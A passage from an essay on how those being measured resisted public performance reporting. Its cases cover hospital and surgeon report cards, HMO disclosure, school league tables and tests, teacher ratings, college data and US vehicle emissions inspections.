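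In his own article, Harper largely concedes the Clinic's point that "nobody used it". He writes that purchasers used such data to reassure themselves and to start conversations with hospitals, and only in "extreme and rare circumstances" to add a hospital to an insurance network or drop one. Surveys had found almost no patients who chose a hospital this way. The Clinic was exaggerating, but employers had not kept the promise that brought the hospitals in. Still, the Clinic's years of arguing about the risk model suggest that it cared how it looked in the reports, which it would have had little reason to do if nobody read them.

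The evidence that the programme worked was also weaker than its organisers thought. Harper reported that death rates had fallen by almost 25%. But a study cited in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that the decline in Cleveland was statistically indistinguishable from the decline in the rest of Ohio. Another study in the review found that the 30-day death rate at Cleveland's average hospitals fell by only half a percentage point. Hospital stays had become 30% shorter, so some patients who would once have died in hospital may have died at home, where the programme did not yet count them.

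### Half the health plans leave in a year

Cleveland lost its report card because one large member could withdraw. Much the same happened more quietly among health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that also manage their members' care. A private accrediting body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, collected standard scores from HMOs, such as the share of older women who had received a mammogram. An HMO could submit its scores, refuse to let the committee publish them, and remain fully eligible for accreditation.

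McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the 329 plans that published their scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them (49%) withdrew from public disclosure. The study compared the top and bottom thirds of plans on each of nine measures. On seven of them, more than half of the bottom third withdrew. Depending on the measure, low scorers were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to withdraw as high scorers. On all nine measures combined, the odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for the bottom third as for the top third. For example, withdrawal rates of 66% for low scorers and 35% for high scorers would produce that ratio.

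The pattern repeated a year later. Of the 292 plans that published in 1998, 67 withdrew, and low scorers were 2.2 to 7 times as likely to do so.

About half of the plans that withdrew kept collecting their scores and sending them to the committee, so cost does not explain most of these departures. McCormick and colleagues think the plans feared another bad result. The researchers had no direct evidence of executives' motives, and one of them, Sidney Wolfe, had campaigned for compulsory disclosure for years. But there are few other plausible reasons for a plan to pay for a score and then hide it.

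The unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted did not happen here. Only about a third of all HMOs published their scores in 1998, so a plan that withheld its scores did not stand out, and employers mostly chose plans on price. The withdrawals also distorted the averages. If three plans score 80, 60 and 40, their average is 60. When the lowest-scoring plan stops publishing, the average rises to 70, although no patient is getting better care.

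Voluntary schemes can also grow. According to *Building a patient-centred nationwide integrated cardiac care registry*, 21 of 30 Dutch heart centres published their results for procedures to open blocked arteries in 2017, and 28 did so by 2022. With nearly every centre taking part, the two that stayed out were conspicuous. A much smaller share of Dutch hospitals, 26 of 72, published results for pacemakers.

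### New York's surgeons and the newspaper lawsuit

New York State began collecting data on bypass surgery in 1989, after officials noticed that death rates varied widely between hospitals. The data included details of each patient's heart condition, which billing records lacked. In 1990 the state health department gave the first results to the New York Times, with numbers in place of the hospitals' names. The names came out the next day, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital.

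The department stopped short of naming individual surgeons. In May 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* described a "Dr. X", who had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients the year before, while some colleagues lost fewer than 5. Officials thought most surgeons did too few operations for a yearly death rate to be fair, and they had a point. If a surgeon with a true death rate of 5% operates on 40 patients, the expected number of deaths is two, but there is about a one in seven chance of four or more through bad luck alone.

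The newspaper Newsday sued under the state's freedom of information law, won, and published the surgeons' death rates in December 1991. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the health department's account of what followed. Doctors were furious. Because the court had ruled that the state could not keep the surgeons' names secret, the state's Cardiac Advisory Committee, made up largely of heart specialists, voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals send in their data without identifying the surgeons.

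In 1992 the two sides reached a compromise. The department would combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time. Over 200 operations, a surgeon with a true death rate of 5% has less than a 1% chance of losing twice as many patients as expected. The department also began to check a sample of the data against medical records every year, and worked hard to teach reporters not to make headlines out of differences of a few tenths of a percentage point.

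New York's reports lasted for reasons other than patients' reliance on them. Chassin and colleagues found that hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* summarises a later analysis by David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum, which found more movement of patients. After the state named a hospital as having high mortality, the hospital did about 10% fewer bypasses, and its death rate over the next year fell by 1.2 percentage points, when the average rate was 2.55%. Part of that fall may be chance, since a hospital is more likely to be listed after an unusually bad year. Even so, the fall suggests that being named prompted hospitals to act.

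An experiment in Wisconsin, described in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, supports this reading. Researchers publicised some hospitals' ratings, gave other hospitals' ratings privately to their managers, and gave a third group no ratings. The hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Their managers seem to have worried about their reputation whether or not patients went elsewhere.

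New York still publishes results for hospitals and doctors, and the committee of heart specialists still guides the statistics. Hospitals that do well, such as Northwell Health, advertise their results, which gives the reports some support among the organisations they measure. Critics argue that the reports lead surgeons to avoid very sick patients.

Pennsylvania shows how a law could sustain a bargain like Cleveland's. In the early 1980s, Pennsylvania employers wanted to cut health benefits, and unions went on strike to stop them. The two sides agreed to press for public data on hospital costs and quality instead. Hospitals and doctors resisted but accepted a compromise law in 1986, which created a council, mostly of business and union representatives, to publish the data. Reporting cost the average hospital an estimated $110,000 in 1989, about 0.36% of its spending, and small hospitals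 paid roughly twice as much per patient as large ones. The hospitals could not leave over the expense, but the legislature could still cut the council's funding. The council's budget fell from $2.6 million to $1.4 million in two years before recovering to $3 million.

### Hospital Compare and the price of silence

By 2002 several hundred American reporting schemes were in operation, each with its own measures. Hospital associations had spent the 1980s opposing publication, but a single standard they helped write was better for hospitals than a dozen written by others, so they now helped found the Hospital Quality Alliance to produce one national set of measures. They told their members that the data would become public in any case, and warned that conflicting reports could cause confusion.

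Congress then gave hospitals a financial reason to take part. Under a 2003 law, hospitals that did not submit data on ten measures would receive 0.4% less from Medicare the following year, a loss of $400,000 for a hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare payments. Reporting was voluntary, but few hospitals could afford to refuse. Medicare's website, Hospital Compare, opened in 2005 with the ten measures, which all tracked whether hospitals gave recommended treatments to patients with conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia.

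In June 2007 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), as HCFA was now called, resumed publishing comparisons of hospital death rates, but very cautiously. California Healthline's *Federal Agency Posts Hospitals' Cardiac Death Rates Online* mentioned the complaints of unfairness that had followed the first releases. CMS put each hospital in one of three groups, better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, and withheld the actual rates. It rated more than 98% of hospitals "as expected", and only seven in the country as worse for heart attacks.

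The statistical method explains part of this. It pulled the results of small hospitals towards the national average, on the grounds that their own figures were unreliable. For example, if the average death rate is 15%, a small hospital with a rate of 30% gets an estimated rate of only 18% when its own record has a weight of one fifth. Edward Hannan, who helped to design New York's system, objected that hospitals which do few procedures often do them worse, so the method can hide the hospitals that patients should avoid. Harlan Krumholz, who led the work for CMS, replied that officials need to be very confident before they call a hospital bad. Klein observed that hospitals criticised other parts of the method but not this one, perhaps because it favoured them.

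CMS met much stronger resistance when it tried to make the results easy to read. It planned to combine 62 measures into a single rating of one to five stars for each hospital and to publish the ratings on 21 April 2016. According to Policy & Medicine's *CMS Delays Hospital Ratings* (2016), hospitals learned in January that 87 of about 3,600 could expect five stars and 858 could expect one or two, which is about two poorly rated hospitals for every congressional district.

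Sixty senators and 225 House members, a majority of each chamber, signed letters asking for a delay in CMS's hospital star ratings. The House letter said members had heard from hospitals in their districts that they could not check whether the method was fair, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *CMS delays launch of new hospital star ratings* (2016). The members also wanted the ratings to allow for hospitals with many poor patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AHA*. Vladeck had raised a similar objection in 1993. CMS postponed the ratings. Four hospital associations then asked for a further delay, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital groups urge CMS to further delay overall star ratings release* reported, but CMS published the ratings in July.

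In 1993 a single official ended federal publication of hospital death rates without a vote. In 2016 majorities of both chambers of Congress obtained a delay of about three months, though that was all they had asked for. By March 2026 CMS was publishing more than 150 hospital measures, according to its *Hospital Quality Initiative Public Reporting* page. The argument over fairness continues, and *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) lists possible unfairness to hospitals with more complex patients among the drawbacks of publishing surgical results.

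### What separated the survivors from the failures?

| Programme | Could those measured leave? | What could end it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal death rates | No | A decision by the head of HCFA | Ended 1993 |
| Cleveland Health Quality Choice | Yes, at no charge | The departure of a large hospital | Ended 1999 |
| Health plans' scores | Yes, at no charge | Gradual withdrawal by low scorers | 49% left in a year |
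| New York heart surgery | No | A decision by the state | Still running |
| Hospital Compare | Yes, for 0.4% of Medicare payments at first | A change in federal law, for the payment penalty | Still running, now called Care Compare |

In each failure, someone who disliked or doubted the results could stop publishing them without breaking a law or losing money. In New York, a court had ruled out keeping the results secret, and under Hospital Compare, hospitals would have lost money by withholding results. Accuracy does not explain the difference. Cleveland's report card collapsed despite having some of the best risk adjustment in the country, while Medicare's 2007 death rates lasted despite relying on billing data, as the abandoned ones had. Use by patients does not explain it either, since they took little notice of the federal figures or, at first, of New York's.

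Five programmes are too few to prove that legal backing makes report cards last, and such backing may partly be a sign of support that would have kept a programme going anyway. New York's health department was committed to its reports before surgeons attacked them, and hospital associations had accepted national reporting before Congress tied money to it. Cleveland is the best evidence that support alone is not enough, because employers there still wanted the reports when the programme closed and were considering asking the state to require them.

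The report cards that lasted also made concessions. New York stopped naming surgeons with few operations, which made its figures fairer. Medicare conceded far more in its 2007 ratings, which rated 98% of hospitals the same and so told patients almost nothing. A study summarised by Medical Xpress (2016) found no link between publishing death rates on Hospital Compare and any improvement in those rates.

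## Who fought the public measurement of schools, and what did they win?

Parents have been far more active in the fights over school results than patients, few of whom took part in the fights over hospital report cards. But parents have not always favored more information. In England in 1993 and New York in 2015, many sided with teachers against tests meant to inform parents.

### The English test boycott

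In 1988 Parliament gave England and Wales a national curriculum, with compulsory tests at ages 7, 11 and 14 in addition to GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. From 1992 the government also published each secondary school's exam results. Newspapers used these to rank schools in league tables by the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. By May 1993 ministers also intended to publish each school's test results at 7 and 14, according to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates.

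Teachers disliked the tables, but they organised around workload. Abrams (1993) reported in *Mixed reaction to Dearing* that a primary teacher might have to judge pupils against 1,000 separate "statements of attainment" in one year. The NASUWT, a large teachers' union, balloted its members on a boycott of the tests. The Independent reported 52,000 votes in favour, although 43% of members did not vote.

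Wandsworth, a London council, went to court to stop the boycott, arguing that the union's real quarrel was with government policy. *Teachers' boycott gets court backing* (Hughes and Macleod, 1993) reports that the judges acknowledged union members' educational objections to the curriculum but found that the ballot paper and the campaign had focused on workload. That made the boycott a lawful trade dispute, and two other unions joined it.

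Parents, school governors, head teachers and independent schools all backed the teachers, according to Tes' *Off the boycott hook*. In research covered by The Independent, two-thirds of those interviewed said they knew little about what went on in school. Parents wanted to know more about their own child's strengths and weaknesses, which a ranking of schools could not show.

The government gave way in stages. In May 1993 the Education Secretary, John Patten, limited the next year's tests to the core subjects. In August ministers agreed to halve the length of the tests and dropped the planned tables for ages 7 and 14, as The Independent's *New school tests mark death of Baker system* reported. They later paid for outside markers and for supply teachers to cover classes. Patten lost his post in 1994, and the National Union of Teachers voted to end its boycott after nearly two years.

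The unions did not get rid of league tables. Sir Ron Dearing, who reviewed the curriculum for the government, suggested that parents could compare schools by reading their prospectuses, but ministers insisted on publishing results at 11 and 16. Tes' *Heads set to wreck tables* describes the arrival of the tables for 11-year-olds, after the boycott had ended. The court case may help to explain why the tables survived. The unions had won the right to boycott work, so once ministers reduced the work, they had much weaker legal grounds for objecting to publication alone. England still measures its schools this way, and the Department for Education last updated its technical guidance, *Primary school accountability* (2016), in September 2026.

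### Wales stops publishing

Unlike teachers in England, teachers in Wales saw school league tables abolished, and they did not have to strike. Devolution had given Wales its own assembly with power over schools. In July 2001, after a public consultation, the Welsh education minister, Jane Davidson, announced that the government would stop publishing tables of secondary schools' results. She called the tables divisive and burdensome and said that teachers and parents opposed them, according to BBC News' *Welsh school league tables abolished* (2001). The unions welcomed the decision and called on England to follow, but England and Scotland continued to publish theirs.

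Wales dropped only the official league tables. Pupils still took the same exams, and each school still had to give its results in its own prospectus. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) used this change to estimate the effect of league tables. It matched 193 Welsh secondary schools with 193 English ones that had similar results, poverty and funding, then compared pupils who took GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008.

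The share of pupils with five good GCSEs rose by 4.8 percentage points in the Welsh schools, from 49.8% to 54.6%, and by 8.3 points in the English schools, from 46.4% to 54.7%. The Welsh gain was 3.5 points smaller. After adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores and other differences, the gap was 3.4 points, or 1.9 GCSE grades per pupil (roughly one grade lower in each of two subjects). Burgess and colleagues compare the loss to the effect of adding eight pupils to a class of 30.

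The loss was largest in schools whose pupils had arrived at their GCSE courses with the weakest results:

| Welsh schools, by pupils' results at 14 | GCSE grades per pupil | Share with five good GCSEs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 points |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 points |
| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 points |
| Top quarter | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 points (not significant) |

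Parents' choices probably explain little of the loss, because it was no larger where schools had more competitors nearby. Burgess and colleagues think it more likely that schools worked harder when a poor result could embarrass them in the newspapers. Hospital managers in Wisconsin seem to have reacted the same way to public ratings. Burgess and colleagues also found no sign that the school tables had increased segregation by income or ability, which critics had often blamed on them.

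One objection is that English schools may simply have become better at raising the number that newspapers printed. But the gap was about as large on average GCSE points, which the rankings did not use, although both measures come from the same exams. Tes' *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* criticised the study for the questions it did not address, and Burgess and colleagues accept that they had no data on schools' wider aims or teachers' morale.

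The cause is also hard to be sure of because only one country changed its policy. England introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales did so in 2007. The gap between the two countries was close to zero in 2004, peaked at 3.9 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.0 by 2008, which is roughly what we would expect if the qualifications raised results first in England and then in Wales. Burgess and colleagues reply that in 2006 such qualifications made up only 4.3% of exam points for a typical English pupil. That is a good reason to doubt that the qualifications caused the whole gap, though they may have exaggerated its peak.

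The Welsh unions' victory was also incomplete. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, 12 chose to report their latest headline result on their website or in their annual report, and the five that did not had significantly lower scores. In 2011 the BBC obtained every school's results through a freedom of information request and ranked them. In *School level performance data* (Andrews, 2011), the minister at the time called the ranking "simplistic" but announced that the government would start sorting schools into bands itself. Wales later paused publication of each school's results and resumed it from 2022/23, according to the government's website for parents, My Local School (2026). The Welsh Government's *Strengthening data use to support learning and improvement in Wales* (2025) sets out plans to report on pupils' wellbeing and preparation for later study too, from autumn 2027.

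### American states set their own pass marks

The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, went much further than publication. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Every pupil was supposed to be "proficient" by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their yearly targets had to offer transfers, then tutoring, and could eventually be placed under new management.

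States accepted all this partly because they could still define "proficient" themselves, each writing its own tests and choosing its own pass mark. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) compared the pass marks by converting them to the scale of a national test that samples pupils in every state. In 2007 the five strictest and five most lenient states were 29 to 30 points apart, when a typical spread between pupils (one standard deviation) was about 35 points. In grade 4 reading, 31 states set the pass mark for "proficient" below the national test's "basic" level. Differences in the difficulty of the standards accounted for about 70% of the variation between states in the share of pupils rated proficient.

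Some states also made their standards easier to meet. Between 2005 and 2007, among states that had changed their tests, the standard became easier in 26 cases and harder in 12, counting each grade and subject separately. However, most states that kept the same tests showed no significant change, so the law did not lead states generally to lower their standards. By 2017 state standards had moved closer to the national one, according to K-12 Dive.

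Several states have since moved back to lower standards. Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) lists Wisconsin, Oklahoma, Alaska and New York. In August 2025 Illinois lowered its proficiency marks in English and mathematics (Vevea, 2025, *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts*). Under the new marks, 53% of pupils would count as proficient in English, up from 41% the year before. The state superintendent, Tony Sanders, said the old marks were wrong because many pupils who just reached them could have earned a C or better in college courses. He may be right, and Illinois raised its science mark at the same time. But the change made it difficult to compare results with those from before the pandemic, at a time when many parents wanted to know how far their children had fallen behind.

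### Rating teachers by their pupils' progress

After 2009 the Obama administration pressed states to use test scores to judge individual teachers. It offered grants to states that did so, and later required states to do so if they wanted an exemption from the 2014 target. Most of these ratings used "value-added" models, which predict each pupil's score from earlier scores and credit the teacher with the difference between the predicted and actual scores. If a class was expected to average 300 and averaged 304, the model would rate its teacher four points above average.

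A single class has too few pupils to measure a teacher precisely. Suppose pupils' scores typically miss the prediction by 20 points for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher. In a class of 25, the average will typically be off by 20 ÷ √25 = 4 points. About one in six average teachers would appear at least four points better than average, and another one in six at least four points worse. Combining several years of results reduces the error, as it did for New York's heart surgeons.

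Like the heart surgeons, New York City's teachers at first failed to keep their ratings private. Their union sued and lost, and in February 2012 the city released the value-added ratings of about 18,000 named teachers. The teachers then won more than the surgeons, who had settled for a minimum number of operations before a surgeon's rating could be published. Within months the state legislature passed a law that let parents see the ratings of their child's current teachers but kept named ratings from the general public. The unions had organised members in every legislative district, which a few hundred heart surgeons could not match.

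### Parents refuse the tests

In 2015 Governor Andrew Cuomo proposed that pupils' test results count for up to half of a New York teacher's rating. Pupils were already taking harder tests based on the Common Core, a set of standards shared by many states. In April 2014 about 5% of eligible pupils skipped the state tests, according to The Chief's *High opt-out nos. on school exams prompt moves to reassure parents*. A year later 20% did, according to state figures reported in *N.Y. Opt-Out Rate Hits 20 Percent on Common-Core Tests* (Ujifusa, 2015). More than 200,000 children skipped the tests in 2015.

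Refusal rates varied widely from place to place. On largely suburban Long Island, 42.6% of eligible pupils refused the English test in the 110 districts that answered a survey for Newsday's *More than 71,700 Long Island students refused to take test* (2015). In New York City only 1.4% did. Education Next's *Opt-Out Reflects the Genuine Concerns of Parents* points out that the city used the scores for admission to middle and high schools and to gifted programmes. Families there had something to lose by refusing. Elsewhere families lost nothing by refusing, so parents did not have to make the sacrifice that usually keeps a large group from organising. Each refusal also made a school's results less reliable.

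Critics thought the teachers' union was using the parents. New York State United Teachers, the state union, publicly encouraged refusals 15 days before the tests, and its president recorded an automated phone call telling members that parents had a right to opt out. The Daily News wrote that the attacks on testing were "orchestrated to protect teachers, not students". The union probably did add to the number of refusals, which were rare in New York City, where the local union's president had warned that they could put federal money at risk, according to Chalkbeat's *Amid a statewide surge, city's opt-out movement is small but growing* (2015). But parents had their own alliance, and many had refused the year before. They also objected to more than the length of the tests. In 2016 the state removed time limits and let teachers vet the questions, yet refusals rose slightly to 21%, according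 to Education Next's *In the News*.

Besides taking up children's time, the public measurement of schools can lower the value of their parents' homes. David Figlio and Maurice Lucas found in 2004 that Florida house prices responded to the letter grades the state gave schools, beyond the effect of the test scores behind the grades. Homeowners near a downgraded school can lose money even if they have no children there. Parents who like a school may also resent the state for calling it a failure. Under No Child Left Behind, a popular suburban school could miss its target because of the results of one small group of pupils.

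The opt-out movement won most of what the teachers' union wanted. In December 2015 New York's education board suspended the use of state test scores in teacher ratings for four years, and in 2019 the legislature stopped requiring their use. The tests continued. Federal law allowed officials to withhold money where fewer than 95% of pupils took the tests, but they had not done so anywhere by August 2015, according to EdSurge's *Is Opt Out In?* (2015).

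### Civil rights groups defend the tests

In May 2015 twelve civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, issued a joint statement against the opt-out movement. They had often objected to the misuse of tests, such as using them to deny pupils a diploma. But they argued that statewide tests were the only consistent evidence of how badly schools were serving black, Hispanic, poor and disabled children. No Child Left Behind had made schools publish results for each of these groups. Without that rule, a school where 85% of 360 white pupils and 35% of 40 black pupils passed could report an overall pass rate of 80% and appear to be doing well.

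The groups also feared that refusals would hide which children most needed help. The pupils who opted out in New York were mostly white and from middle-class or wealthy areas, but pupils with low scores the year before were more likely to refuse than those with high scores, according to Education Next's *Behind the Headline*. A suburban district could therefore lack current scores for its weakest pupils.

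Opponents of the tests replied that publishing the gaps for ten years had not closed them. The research partly supports both sides. Burgess and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, which found that No Child Left Behind modestly improved nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics but had no effect on their reading. They also cite a 2005 study by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, which found that state accountability systems raised scores only where poor results had direct consequences, and that black pupils gained least. Evidence from Wales suggests that publicity alone can matter, at least where newspapers rank every school each year.

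The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 kept the yearly tests, the separate results for each group and the requirement to test 95% of pupils, but removed most of the federal consequences. It dropped the 2014 target and most federal penalties, left states to decide what happens when too few pupils take part, and barred the federal government from dictating how states rate teachers. Teachers' unions and state governors both supported it. Civil rights groups secured a requirement that states identify and act to improve the lowest-performing 5% of schools receiving federal aid for poor pupils, but each state chooses the action. Opponents of measurement could win these changes more easily than the abolition of the tests, because few legislators wanted to vote to hide results from parents, while returning decisions to the states appealed to both parties.

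### Colleges keep the federal government from counting

Colleges fought at an earlier stage, over whether the government could collect the data at all. The main federal graduation rate covered only first-time, full-time students, and a student who transferred and finished elsewhere did not count as a graduate of the first college. In 2006 a commission appointed by Education Secretary Margaret Spellings recommended a system, with privacy safeguards, that would follow individual students from one college to another and show how they fared.

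The National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities, which lobbies for private non-profit colleges, led the opposition. It argued that the government had no business keeping a file on every student, including those who took no federal money. In 2008 Congress banned a federal database of this kind. Amy Laitinen and Clare McCann, in *College Blackout* (2014), blamed the association for putting its members' interests ahead of students'. The privacy objection was serious, since such a database would hold records on millions of people and could leak or be put to new uses. But most colleges already sent student-level records to the National Student Clearinghouse, a private non-profit, which suggests that they also cared about who would control the results. Associations of public colleges were more favourable to the idea. Students at public colleges often transfer, so the old graduation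 rate made many of these colleges look worse than they were.

In August 2013 President Obama proposed that the government rate colleges on access, cost and results, and that Congress later give more aid to students at highly rated colleges. The private colleges' association and the American Council on Education, which represents colleges of all kinds, objected. They said that no formula could fairly compare a music conservatory with a community college, and that ratings based on graduates' pay would penalise colleges that train teachers and social workers. Prominent Republicans in Congress also opposed the plan. The administration dropped the ratings in June 2015. That September it published much of the underlying data on the College Scorecard website, which lets students compare colleges' costs, graduation rates and former students' earnings but gives colleges no overall rating.

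The colleges have kept one of their two victories and partly lost the other. In February 2022 the House of Representatives voted to replace the database ban with a student-level system as part of a large bill on competition with China, but negotiators left the measure out of the final law. A law of July 2025 ties money to results, though in a narrower form. An undergraduate programme loses access to federal student loans if, in two years out of three, its graduates' median earnings fall below those of workers with only a high-school diploma. The test covers only students who completed the programme, so a programme can pass even if most of its students drop out.

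## How did carmakers, garages and drivers resist stricter emissions tests?

Emissions tests affect almost every household with a car, because new models need approval before sale and owners in areas with dirty air must have their cars inspected regularly. American drivers and garages defeated a stricter inspection in the mid-1990s. European carmakers could not stop a stricter approval test after 2015, but they won permission for new cars to emit more than the legal limit on the road.

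### Why the EPA stopped trusting garages

In 1990 Congress required 22 states and the District of Columbia, which had serious smog or carbon monoxide problems, to adopt "enhanced" inspections. Most existing inspections measured a car's exhaust while the engine idled. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred a new test called IM240, in which an inspector runs the car on rollers for 240 seconds, speeding up and slowing down as if in traffic. Idle tests miss nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, because engines produce them mainly when working hard.

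Inspections do the most good by identifying the few dirtiest cars. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* cites a National Research Council finding that fewer than 10% of vehicles produce more than half the emissions of any given pollutant.

The EPA also wanted to separate testing from repair, because in many states private garages did both. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1996) explains that a mechanic might pass a dirty car because its owner was a regular customer, or because the garage had already repaired its emission controls. The EPA once removed the catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, from 38 cars and took the cars to garages around St Louis. *Pennsylvania's Cancellation of Its Federal Clean Air Act Automobile Emissions Inspection Program* (Parks, 1996) reports that 76% of the garages passed them.

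The EPA's rule of November 1992 let states keep testing cars in garages but halved the credit they earned for most garage tests. For a whole inspection programme, the discount was usually 35% to 45%. A state that expected to cut pollution by 100 tons a day might therefore get credit for 60 and have to cut the other 40 elsewhere, often from factories. A state without an adequate plan could lose federal highway money. Critics said the discount amounted to a requirement for "test-only" stations, but a federal court upheld it in 1994.

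The St Louis experiment is good evidence that garages passed cars they should have failed, but it does not show that test-only stations would cut pollution by twice as much. A 1994 RAND study for a California Senate committee found no empirical evidence that testing had to be separate from repair. Another Californian study found little difference between the two systems. The EPA rejected both studies' methods, and GAO found no consensus in the research. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Air Pollution*, had questioned why the EPA chose IM240 before looking into a cheaper test that might have given similar results.

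### What garages and drivers stood to lose

The equipment for one IM240 lane cost more than $140,000. A typical garage tested about 1,000 cars a year, which would fall to 500 if each car came in every two years. At 500 tests a year, the equipment would cost the garage $56 per test over five years, before wages or interest. A large station testing 10,000 cars a year would pay $2.80 per test. Small garages could not compete on those terms, even without the discount, and those in Pennsylvania would also have had to scrap machines that had cost them $7,000 to $9,000 each.

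Garages were divided over the stricter tests, since cars that failed would bring in repair work. One Pennsylvania garage owner expected the stricter test to bring in 10% more business. At a Texas legislative hearing on suspending the new tests, independent garages spoke in favor and members of the Automobile Service Association of Texas spoke against.

The test fee was a small part of the cost to drivers. Pennsylvania's new test would have cost $17 every two years, about the same as the existing $8 a year. But officials and the testing company expected 20% to 30% of cars to fail, and the EPA put the average repair at $120. With a failure rate of 25%, repairs would average $30 per test across all drivers, though some might need a new catalytic converter for more than $700. Owners of failed cars would also have to drive to a garage and then back to the station for another test.

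### Texas cancels its programme after two weeks

Texas hired Tejas Testing Technology to run test-only stations in Dallas, Houston and a smaller industrial area from January 1995. Houston Press recalled that business, environmentalists and the state regulator had all supported the plan. Industry had a clear interest in it, because factories would have to make any emissions cuts that drivers did not.

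Few drivers knew about the stricter tests in advance. State representative Peggy Hamric said officials had held back publicity until after the November 1994 election, according to *Capitol Offenses*, a Texas Observer article strongly critical of the programme's cancellation. Later that month, Tejas offered free trial tests in Houston. Hundreds of drivers queued for hours, and a local talk-radio host took up their complaints. Hamric, who sponsored the House bill to end the programme, said she received more phone calls about it than about almost anything else in her time in office.

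On 16 January 1995 the Texas Senate voted 31–0 to suspend the tests for 90 days. The House Research Organization's *Three-month suspension of the vehicle emissions inspection program* (1995) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the suspension said the state was inconveniencing every driver to catch a few polluters, and that 27 stations were too few for Houston. Tejas, the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club opposed it, pointing to nearly two million Texans with chronic lung disease and arguing that the state could fix the programme while it was running. Three days after the Senate vote, the EPA told legislators they could suspend the tests for three months without penalty, which removed the most urgent reason to keep them.

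The legislature, with the support of the new governor, George W. Bush, replaced the programme with simpler tests at garages. Tejas, which said it had spent $100 million, went bankrupt and sued. A judge awarded it $200 million, and the Texas Observer reports that the company settled for $160 million. The state took most of the money from an environmental fund.

Olson's theory would not have predicted this result. Millions of drivers, none with much money at stake, beat a company that could lose $100 million and had hired more than a dozen lobbyists. Drivers lost almost nothing by phoning, just as most New York parents later lost nothing by refusing a school test. The queues gave drivers the same grievance at the same time, and the radio publicised it. People with lung disease had more at stake, but they could not tell which of their bad days cleaner cars would have prevented.

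Texas brought back stricter tests in May 2002. Garages ran older cars on rollers and checked the onboard computers of cars built since 1996. They could charge up to $27 for the emissions test, more than the $23 every two years that Houston drivers had refused to pay, but there was no comparable revolt. This time garages kept the business, and the state promised those that bought equipment early $675 a month in compensation if it cancelled the programme within three years. Poorer drivers could get up to $600 towards repairs. Texans may also have become more worried about smog, but the higher fee suggests that price was not the main objection in 1995. The Texas Health & Safety Code's *Inspection Stations; Quality Control Audits* still directs officials to make "all reasonable efforts to preserve the present decentralized system".

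### Pennsylvania tests the EPA's resolve

Pennsylvania had already lost one fight with the federal government over inspections. In 1981 its legislature banned spending on an earlier programme. A federal court responded by freezing most highway funding, and in 1983 the legislators gave in.

Under the 1990 law, the state signed a contract with Envirotest, which would build 86 stations and recover its investment from fees. Residents objected to stations near their homes, and a Gallup poll found that 90% of the state's American Automobile Association members opposed the programme. In November 1994 the legislature overrode the governor's veto and delayed the start. The state stood to lose an estimated $900 million in highway money, and the EPA's regional administrator, Peter Kostmayer, had promised to play "hardball", but the EPA imposed no penalty. Kostmayer later admitted that the agency had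 feared Congress would make the Clean Air Act ineffective if the agency did not yield.

In October 1995 a new governor, Tom Ridge, cancelled the programme. Pennsylvania paid Envirotest $145 million, mostly from a fund for the medical costs of people hurt in car accidents. That came to about $25 for each of the 5.9 million vehicles due for testing, more than each test would have cost.

Pennsylvania risked losing highway money under federal law in both disputes, and the legislature backed down only when a court withheld the money. Parks argues that legislators in the 1990s took a calculated risk, knowing that Congress and the Supreme Court had become more sympathetic to states. *Auto Emissions* describes a settlement with two public-interest groups through which the state later introduced new emissions tests.

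### Congress removes the discount

Section 348 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104–59* (1995), a highway law passed in November 1995, barred the EPA from requiring test-only IM240 programmes and from automatically discounting garage inspections. A state could now propose its own estimate of how much pollution its garages would prevent. If the estimate was made in good faith and the plan was otherwise lawful, the EPA had to accept it for up to 18 months while the state collected data. States therefore received full credit before producing evidence, whereas previously they had needed evidence to escape the discount.

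The law left the air-quality targets in place, so its supporters could say they were only giving states more flexibility. But the number of states planning test-only systems fell from 19 in August 1994 to nine in December 1995. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1998) found that only two of the 23 states had begun enhanced testing by the EPA's January 1995 deadline, and only 12 had by April 1998. Politics was one cause, but 13 states also had trouble getting equipment or software.

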